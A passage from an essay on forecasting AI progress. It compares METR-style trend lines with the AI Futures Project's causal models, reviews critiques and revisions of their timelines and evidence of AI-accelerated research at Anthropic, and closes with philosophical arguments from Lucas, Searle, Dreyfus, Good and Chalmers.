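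That result depends on neither the starting horizon nor the required one. As titotal pointed out, AI could start at a horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the curve would still reach it by the same date. When a Reddit user started the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still around the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035, presumably because the runs with steady doublings needed 36 more of them, which would take about 13 years.

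Running the model backwards also gave odd results. It implied a research multiplier of about 0.6 in 2022, although a multiplier of 1 was supposed to mean no help from AI. titotal also found that the simulation never used the curve Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted to RE-Bench scores, and instead used date ranges they had entered themselves.

In titotal's runs of the benchmarks-and-gaps method with Lifland's inputs, removing the effect of AI speeding up AI research made the median forecast four years later.

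### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project, which had already paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, replied in detail in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The odd multiplier came from a bug. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, AI sped up algorithmic progress 3.06 times in the code, when Lifland had meant 1.87. Fixing this alone moved the median nine months later. This fix and other corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

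The group replied to the nanosecond test that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the starting doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable rather than as time passes. At a horizon 36 doublings below 15 minutes, the doubling time would have been about 16 years.

This is a fair answer to the test, but the measured horizon still has very little influence on the date, which depends almost entirely on T₀ and d. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last instead of 10%, the curve takes 90 months to reach infinity instead of 45. The original model used 10% with no range around it.

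The group also defended the shape of the curve. AI that can do at least 80% of the coding tasks people can do, whatever their length, has an infinite 80% horizon by definition. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so growth has to speed up at some point before such AI arrives. The group added that the skills needed for long projects, such as planning and noticing mistakes, carry over well from one long project to another. titotal had doubted that long tasks get easier for AI in this way, because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

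The argument from infinity works if such AI is coming, but it doesn't show when the speed-up would happen. Lifland's intuition was that the speed-up would become substantial at task lengths between weeks and months. When he compared the difficulty of different task lengths without seeing what his answers implied, he got a d of about 0.93 for the step from hours to weeks and 0.7 for the step from weeks to years. By his own estimates, the curve was too steep for shorter tasks.

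Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought much of the dispute was about how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asked too much. Lifland and titotal also disagreed about what forecasts are for. titotal offered no alternative forecast and recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that somebody deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, even if only that it is far away.

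### The AI Futures Model

At the end of the month, the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), whose three stages cover the arrival of automated research and what happens afterwards.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The group still extends METR's time-horizon trend, but as a function of effective compute instead of the date. Horizons therefore grow more slowly if a company runs short of chips or money, and faster if AI speeds up research.

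The middle stage is about research taste, the group's name for skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coders carry out experiments faster, but the shortage of chips soon limits them. With better taste, researchers learn more from each experiment. This stage ends when AI reaches the level of a superhuman AI researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

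In the final stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast taste improves relative to how fast ideas get harder to find, a comparison like the one between α and β. With median inputs, taste improves too slowly. If nothing else were improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the last, though the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations. In the 2025 model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. The full model also includes growing supplies of chips, so progress can be fast even when taste alone wouldn't keep it accelerating.

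AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the inputs rest on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". METR has measured the horizons of existing models, but the horizon an automated coder would need is a judgment, and so is the rate at which doublings get shorter. The estimate of how fast taste improves rests partly on data, because the group inferred it from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on other measures. Kokotajlo would have preferred to extend a trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, but nobody had a good series of measurements.

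With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did. About two of those years came from AI speeding up research less before then. The old model had ignored diminishing returns, which amounts to setting β to zero. Including experiments as an input added about a year, slower growth in chips and staff added another, and the rest came from revised estimates, mostly of the horizon trend. The group said better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

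The model gave Lifland a date of late 2030 for the automated coder, but he moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet and for shortages of training data.

### Eighteen months earlier, three months later

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecast back towards the present on 2 April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

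They had switched to METR's January task set and added three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo then lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one.

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't separate the effects of these changes, but a simplified calculation that leaves out the research loop and any shortage of chips gives an idea of their size. In this calculation, the 80% horizon starts at one hour and each doubling takes 8% less time than the last, which was the group's median assumption.

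| Current doubling time | Three-year horizon required | One-year horizon required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 45 months | 41 months |
| 4 months | 32 months | 30 months |

The faster doubling time shortens the wait by about a year, while cutting the requirement by two thirds shortens it by only two to four months. Together they shorten it by about 15 months, which is close to the year and a half that Kokotajlo's median moved.

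The shape of the curve, which isn't on the list of changes, matters more than either. With steady doublings of 5.5 months, reaching a three-year horizon would take 69 months instead of 45. Kokotajlo had found a similar effect in the full model in December. Assuming a plain exponential moved his date five years later, to 2034, though also assuming a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. Forecasters can check the doubling time against METR's data every few months, but they can't yet determine the curve's shape from those data.

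### Checking a model of this kind

Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential AI forecasting models as thoroughly as climate and economic models are tested. Readers can do a little of this testing themselves, since Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model both have online versions.

A reader can test a causal model by changing one input at a time, across the range that informed people would defend, and recording how far the forecast date moves. The next steps are to check whether anyone has measured the two or three inputs that move it most, and then to change some of them together. In the AI Futures Model, inputs that bring the superhuman coder forward also tend to make later progress faster, a link that a reader would miss by varying the inputs separately. Doublings shorten at least as fast as they did in the 2025 model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of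 those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

Testing a model with absurd inputs is a good way to find faults that plausible inputs hide. One such input is a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. Another is a million researchers sharing a single chip, which should bring research almost to a halt. A third is AI that contributes nothing to research, which should produce the same forecast as the model without the feedback loop. Running a model backwards can also reveal faults, and titotal used this method to find a bug that shifted the forecast by nine months.

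Another check is whether a simpler model fits the past equally well. METR's straight line has two adjustable numbers, a starting point and a slope. By titotal's count, the full time-horizon model had about nine, and METR had published only 11 data points. titotal also fitted two curves with three adjustable numbers each, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

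When a simpler model fits as well, past data don't support adding the extra parts, so they need some other justification. The research loop may still be right, because AI did very little AI research before 2025, and a model without the loop would fit those years well even if the loop were about to drive most progress. A fairer test is how well a model predicts the next year or two. The AI Futures Model did poorly on that test in November 2026, erring on the slow side. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up from AI as large as the one they now inferred from METR's report on Anthropic.

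## Choosing between a trend line and a causal model

METR's straight line and the AI Futures Model start from much the same measurements but often give different dates, partly because they are used to answer different questions.

A trend line predicts what will happen if the causes of the past pattern keep acting as before. A causal model also predicts what will happen if one of those causes changes, but the forecaster has to assume how much each cause contributes, and may assume wrongly.

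Suppose a capability index has been rising by ten points a year, and a forecaster credits six of those points to growth in computing power and four to better algorithms. If both continue, the trend line and the causal model both give a rise of 20 points over two years. If a chip shortage halves the growth in computing power, the trend line still gives 20 points, at least until new scores change its slope. The model gives three plus four points a year, or 14 over two years. But if computing power actually contributed four points a year and algorithms six, the correct figure is 16. If both causes grew steadily, every split fits the past equally well, so the forecaster can't find the right one from the index alone. Finding it takes separate evidence, such as experiments that retrain an old system with new methods.

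### Simple and complex methods

Research on forecasting in general favors simple methods. In 1982 the researcher Spyros Makridakis published the first of several forecasting competitions, in which experts used the earlier values of real business and economic data to forecast the later ones. The first competition used 1,001 data series, and the third, in 2000, used 3,003. In both, sophisticated statistical methods did not reliably beat simple ones such as exponential smoothing, which averages past values and gives recent ones more weight.

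Complex methods did better in later rounds. An engineer at Uber won the fourth, in 2018, by combining exponential smoothing with a neural network. This combination was almost 10% more accurate than a plain average of three smoothing methods, but all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than that average. Machine learning methods clearly won the fifth round, in which teams forecast Walmart's sales and could also use data on prices and special events. Even so, more than 90% of the teams failed to beat the best simple benchmark.

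In *Simple versus complex forecasting* (2015), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong (not the Armstrong who classified AI predictions) reviewed 32 papers. The balance of evidence did not favor complexity in any of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the errors of complex methods were 27% larger on average.

This is a good reason to start with a trend line, but it is a weaker argument against causal models than it seems. Green and Armstrong called a method simple if the people using the forecast could easily understand it, and a causal model with three or four well-measured inputs can meet that standard. Most of the competition data also came from businesses and economies whose workings changed little over the months or years being forecast. None of those series could speed up its own growth, as AI might.

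### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026 forecasters got unusually direct evidence on whether AI was doing this. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

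METR's main measure was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR estimated that the new pace was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A forecast that extended the old trend line from October 2025 would have predicted about half the progress Anthropic then made.

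Other reasonable analyses, including some that estimated the difficulty of the test questions differently, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, METR got 1.4. It said the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

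METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. So the public can examine the trend, but has to take the causal claim largely on METR's authority.

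People working from public data soon suggested other causes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist, who had criticised Cotra's anchors, pointed out that progress in OpenAI's models had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that progress in Anthropic's had not. Each company's progress had sped up once, by a factor of about two, so Anthropic's change might be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Nobody attributed the 2024 change to AI coding assistants, which weren't yet good enough.

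Another forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and argued that the points also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. On this reading, AI may still have helped, but by less.

These explanations of the past year lead to different forecasts for the next one. If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, the index should keep rising at around 29 points a year. If a larger family of models caused much of the rise, growth should be slower until the company introduces another. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the index should soon rise faster than 29 points a year. A trend line fitted to the past year gives 29 points whichever explanation is correct.

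The difference matters for policy as well as for dates. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and a plausible case that AI research automation is the reason. A trend line can test only the first condition. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who didn't work on METR's assessment or see the redacted parts, thought it had already done so.

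### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

The day after METR published, Cotra estimated that if AI had doubled Anthropic's progress, the company's researchers would have to be working perhaps ten times faster. Her calculation is a small causal model, and each step needs an assumption.

Cotra assumed that training compute was still growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to provide all of the extra growth in effective compute. For total progress to double, algorithms would have to improve more than twice as fast. She estimated 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it were uncertain.

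The rates used earlier show how to calculate such a number. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, algorithms supply about 56% of the growth on a logarithmic scale and compute supplies the other 44%. To double total growth on that scale without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve about 2.8 times as fast.

Next she assumed that research labor and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, so α in the research production function is one half. She also assumed that this computing power had stayed on its old path. Labor must then rise by the square of the speed-up, so algorithms that improve two to three times as fast require researchers to work four to nine times as fast.

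The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months researchers need more help just to keep up the new pace. That brought Cotra's estimate to about ten times, though she called it very uncertain. It means each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which would achieve far more than ten times as many researchers, because people in large teams get in each other's way.

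Small changes near the start of this chain make a big difference at the end. The table uses the same 56% share and leaves out the last step.

| Total progress due to AI, relative to the old pace | Algorithmic progress | Researcher speed needed | The same, with twice the expected computing for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 times | 2.8 times | 7.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 2.5 times |
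| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 1.2 times |

The middle row is based on METR's figure of 1.9, with 80% of the increase attributed to AI. The bottom row is calculated the same way from METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers. So researchers might be working nearly eight times as fast or hardly any faster, depending on which index calculation is right and how many chips Anthropic gave its researchers.

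Karthik Tadepalli, a blogger, at first largely endorsed METR's findings. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) now objects mainly that METR ruled out faster growth in compute for training but not in compute for experiments. He thinks Anthropic very likely gave its researchers more chips, since a company should want to do so when its researchers become more productive. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, he calculates that twice the expected compute for experiments would by itself make total progress 1.24 times as fast.

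He also doubted that anybody at Anthropic would accept what the higher figures imply. If AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. The 98% is consistent with a rule that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so working seven times as fast would take 49 times as many people. By the same reasoning, the company should also prefer losing 91% of its computing for experiments to losing those models.

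OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this amounts to working about 1.3 times as fast and raises total progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison isn't quite fair to Cotra, because the answers leave out the help GPT-5.2 already gave with research, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less than Anthropic's.

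Two other estimates are higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them 12 times as fast in October, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But they answered by clicking emoji, and Tadepalli suspects that people who call themselves 12 times as productive would hesitate to claim the equivalent 1,100% gain. The other estimate is based on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) found that this increase implied researchers were working more than twice as fast under every economic model he tried, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed.

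I would trust "more than twice" further than "ten times", because it takes fewer steps to reach and could be true even if Anthropic bought a lot of extra chips.

### How the AI Futures Project revised its dates

The AI Futures Project had to decide what to do with a causal model that had just produced an inaccurate forecast. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that better modelling had made them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they inferred from METR's report that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the probability of that speed-up had been less than 4%.

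They then used several simple methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher, and compared them with the full model.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
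| Keep only the full model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

In the first row, the later date allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The dates in the second row depend on whether AI was already helping substantially a year earlier. The full model's date is earlier partly because it includes further acceleration from automation, which the first four methods all leave out. The other reason, according to Lifland and colleagues, is that the runs matching the new data usually have AI with better research taste in September 2026. In the median case, its taste is as good as a typical human researcher's.

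In the last row, the forecaster runs the model many times with different inputs and throws out the runs that don't match what has since happened. If fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs have a speed-up of at least 1.7, the new forecast comes from those runs alone. This filtering is the right procedure if the model's structure is correct and the true inputs happened to be unusual. But a result that was so unlikely under the model is also a reason to suspect its structure, which filtering can't fix. Also requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because it ruled out many of the runs in which AI's contribution was growing fastest.

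Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. The first possible fault they list involves coding AI that is close to the level of an automated coder. The model's history also suggests a fault there. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt the model in December 2025, it lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and METR's report suggested that the new estimate was too low.

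Their estimates of current conditions may also have been too low. In August Kokotajlo thought AI was making coding about twice as fast, although an April survey of Anthropic staff had given an average of four times. Under Cotra's assumption of equal weights, doubling the speed of all research labor would raise total progress only about 1.2-fold. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had likewise expected a speed-up of just 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. He thought people making large revisions in November had ignored what the companies were already telling them.

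The update reported that all its authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

Tadepalli thinks the second forecast goes beyond the evidence. METR studied how AI speeds up AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence often accept that this speedup will happen, but they doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly master other fields, where data may be hard to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that. Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, whose newest models had largely caught up on public benchmarks. He argues that if having the best internal AI determined who makes progress, a company that seemed to be behind should have fallen further back. He concedes that DeepMind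 may still trail on unreleased models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepted the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. He warned that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. The table shows this too, as its earliest and latest dates are about 16 months apart. February 2027 is the date most vulnerable to error because it depends on both METR's guess about the cause and the model's account of what happens next being right.

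### What a six-week delay changes

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, while other research continued. How much later would dangerous AI arrive as a result?

A forecaster can't answer this with a trend line. They could slide the whole line six weeks to the right, which lowers the forecast for any given date by about 3.3 points at 29 points a year, but this would be correct only if all progress stopped during the delay. They could also leave the line alone, which assumes that the delay has no effect. The past scores don't help them choose, because the line has no separate term for pretraining.

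The AI Futures Model can represent the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the model postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of six weeks. Most of the work continues in the model because researchers keep finding better algorithms with help from the company's existing AI. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low.

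Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day wait. Such a wait slows the research loop itself. In Lifland's runs, a 14-day wait maintained throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

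Gould and Bostock (2026) ran a similar test in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. They are longer than the waits themselves, probably because each slower round of research also makes the next one start later. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland isn't independent support.

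A model that has just made a bad forecast can still be useful for questions like these. If it puts superintelligence a year too early both with and without the delay, the difference between the two dates may be about right. But an error in the part of the model that the policy affects won't cancel out. If OpenAI's recent fall in pretraining loss means that pretraining now contributes more than it does in the model, six weeks without it would delay Anthropic by more than three days. A user should vary pretraining's contribution before repeating the three-day figure.

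### Which one to use

For forecasts of the next few months, and usually up to about a year, the trend since its last clear bend is a good starting point. The forecasting competitions support this, and an error in the slope has little time to grow. Longer forecasts are riskier, even when every underlying driver continues. In March 2025, Todd correctly expected four drivers of AI progress to keep working, but the figures he gave for a "continuation of trend" by the end of 2026 proved too low (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

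A forecast several years ahead requires forecasting the causes too. Training compute that grows fourfold a year grows about a millionfold in ten years, which takes money and electricity. A trend line can continue past the point where either runs out. A causal model at least requires the forecaster to estimate how much of each will be available, preferably as a range.

The stability of a trend's causes can matter more than how far ahead the forecast looks. A forecaster can list the causes and check whether each can continue at its old pace and whether a new one has appeared. Moore's law continued through many changes in chip design, so its trend deserved trust for a long time. The trend in Anthropic's index deserved less trust in late 2025, because Anthropic's models had started to contribute to the research that the index measured. When a cause is changing like this, it helps to run a causal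 model alongside the trend and find which assumption makes their dates differ. If nobody has measured that assumption, the forecast should include both dates.

"What if" questions need a causal model however near or far the forecast date is, even if the model is only a few lines of arithmetic. These questions are also becoming harder to avoid. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters did well on AI capabilities by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs, but that politics and economics will increasingly shape what happens, and the same methods have a worse record there. For example, no reliable trend line shows whether governments will impose a waiting period. A forecaster can give one date with the waiting period and another without it, and state separately how likely it is.

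## What philosophical argument can and cannot forecast

Trends and causal models need measurements, but a philosophical argument can be made without them. People have argued from premises alone that no machine could ever match the mind, that machines will improve themselves until they far surpass us, and that almost any advanced AI will seek power. Few of them were trying to make a forecast, so the reader has to work out what forecast, if any, follows from their arguments.

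To assess a forecast based on philosophical argument, a reader can write out the premises and conclusion and look for premises the author needs but didn't state. The reader can then check whether the argument shows that something could happen or that it will, and finally extract a claim that somebody could observe to be false. Armstrong and colleagues allow the reader to supply premises the author never consciously held, since the aim is to find where people really disagree. They also warn against the old debating trick of exaggerating an opponent's claim until it looks absurd while reducing one's own until it is easy to defend.

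This treatment usually leaves a weaker claim than the original. In one of their examples, Bruce Edmonds argues that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible situation. A program could still beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so the argument rules out almost nothing as a forecast.

### Two arguments against thinking machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that no machine can be a complete model of the mind. His first premise is that every machine is a concrete version of a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Kurt Gödel had shown that any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic has a sentence that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved that sentence, it would contradict itself, so the sentence is unprovable and therefore true. The machine can't produce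 it as a truth, but a person looking at the system from outside can see that it is true. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence of its own.

According to Armstrong and colleagues, the hidden premise in Lucas's argument is that a real program behaves like a logically perfect formal system. Lucas did consider machines that make mistakes. He thought his argument still applied to a machine that corrected itself, and failed only for a fundamentally inconsistent one, which would affirm any statement.

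A language model doesn't fit either description. Its chips follow their rules exactly, but the sentences it prints aren't theorems of those rules. It can get a sum wrong while every chip works perfectly, and its output can contain a contradiction without containing every other statement too. Gödel's theorem doesn't limit such a collection of sentences. Lucas might have replied that such a machine is a poor model of a mind, but people do arithmetic in much the same way.

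He also wrote that if a machine became so complex that nobody could understand it from its parts, and it then got the Gödel question right, he would say it was no longer a machine. Its success therefore couldn't refute him. This reply doesn't apply to today's AI, because a computer runs it by fixed instructions plus random choices from a definite list, which he counted as mechanical.

Almost nothing in Lucas's original argument can be tested by observation. He accepted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and he called the question they cannot answer "niggling". An AI that did all the world's paid work would not refute his conclusion. Armstrong and colleagues derive a weaker prediction from the intuition behind the argument, that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. This prediction has little support in 2026. AI writes most of Anthropic's code and helps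 with the research behind its own successors, and forecasters who expect that work to slow down worry about chips and data rather than self-reference.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. He gets so good at following the rules that his answers to questions about Chinese stories are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

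Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a second mind that understands Chinese could exist in the same head without the man noticing. The argument depends on our intuitions about a man in a room being a reliable guide to whether programs can understand.

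Whoever is right, Searle's argument sets no limit on what AI can do. He assumes perfect performance from the start, so a chatbot that discusses novels in Chinese neither confirms nor refutes the argument. He also thought that machines can think, since people are machines of the right kind, and that whether other materials would also work was an empirical question.

Armstrong and colleagues still extract three predictions from the intuitions around the thought experiment. One, which proved right, was that the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols with labels such as "red" and "block", would fail because the labels gave only an illusion of understanding. Another was that philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning might help people design better AI. They count this as correct too, because the field moved away from symbolic programs. That seems generous, since the move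 succeeded mainly because networks could learn from huge amounts of data.

The third prediction was that a team using brain-like components would be more likely to succeed than an equally good team writing ordinary programs. In 2014 it was too early to judge. By 2026 it looks wrong, since the leading models run on ordinary digital chips. These models are neural networks, an idea borrowed loosely from the brain, but that doesn't support the prediction, because Searle denied that even a program simulating every nerve cell firing in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese.

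### Dreyfus and the boundary that wasn't near

Hubert Dreyfus did set a limit on AI performance. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, Dreyfus (1965) compared such claims with the results and found early success followed by unexpected difficulty in every area he examined. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's clearest failure.

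He attributed this to three things people do that digital computers can't: they keep a mass of possibly relevant facts at the edge of their attention, they can tell what is essential, and they tolerate ambiguity until the context settles it. He gave the example of betting on a horse, where the horse's age, jockey and past results are usually enough, but it occasionally matters that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such fact, but if it left them out, it would sometimes do worse than a sensible person.

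He then sorted intelligent activities by how well computers could handle them, which makes his claims unusually easy to check. The last column compares his claims with what has happened since.

| Activity | Examples from 1965 | Prospects according to Dreyfus | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-for-word translation, trial and error in a maze | Good | Done early |
| Simple formal problems | Checkers, routine logic | Good | Done early |
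| Complex formal problems | Chess, go, hard theorems | Slight | Programs proved an open conjecture in algebra in 1996, beat the chess champion in 1997 and beat a top go player in 2016 |
| Informal activities | Riddles, natural translation, recognising distorted patterns | None | Everyday uses of neural networks |

He was right about the following decade, and Simon was badly wrong. The chess prediction came true 30 years late, and the theorem took almost as long. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since the 1930s.

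Dreyfus went wrong when he treated his list of difficulties as a limit. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines until somebody developed non-digital machines. His argument about ambiguity was meant to show that a boundary existed, "near or far off". He inferred that it was near from slowing progress in the areas he examined, which was a trend extrapolation from about ten years of results.

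The argument about ambiguity tacitly assumes that a digital computer can use only what a programmer has spelled out. But a neural network learns from examples to treat "bank" differently beside "river" and beside "loan", even though the chip it runs on handles only definite numbers. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who suggested a computer that works with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Dreyfus assumed that this would take a different kind of machine, but different software and far more computing power were enough.

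Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, spotted a version of this mistake at the time. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he complained that Dreyfus treated his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none existed. It took decades to show that Papert was right about this. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) judged that neural networks outperformed people in three of the four fields Dreyfus had examined, all except problem solving. That exception is weaker now that models complete software tasks that take a person 12 hours.

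A more careful reader in 1965 could have accepted the description of the difficulties without accepting the boundary. The forecast that programs that need every fact spelled out would do badly at ordinary language was useful, and it held for decades.

### From a better designer to an explosion

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would be left far behind.

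That takes three sentences and leaves a lot out. The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out premise by premise. In Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, "AI" means human-level intelligence, "AI+" means more than that, and "AI++" is as far above the smartest person as that person is above a mouse. In outline:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
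3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument applies only if no war, disaster, decision to stop or other obstacle prevents what it describes. The argument therefore describes a scenario, and a government ban on the research would not refute it. The second premise also requires that people created AI by a method they can improve. If they had copied a human brain without understanding it, they might not know how to make the copy smarter.

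Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. He complained in a post for IEET, a technology think tank, that the three levels were undefined and the premises unsupported. The published paper does argue for each premise, but the complaint about definitions still has some merit. Current models do well on research mathematics and poorly on some tasks that people find easy, so it's hard to place them on a single scale from AI to AI++.

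Most of the dispute is about the third premise. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability rises 117-fold after 50 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, every generation still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The explosion therefore also requires that the gains not shrink too fast, a premise Good didn't state. Chalmers saw this and assumed that a more intelligent system is proportionately better at designing intelligent systems.

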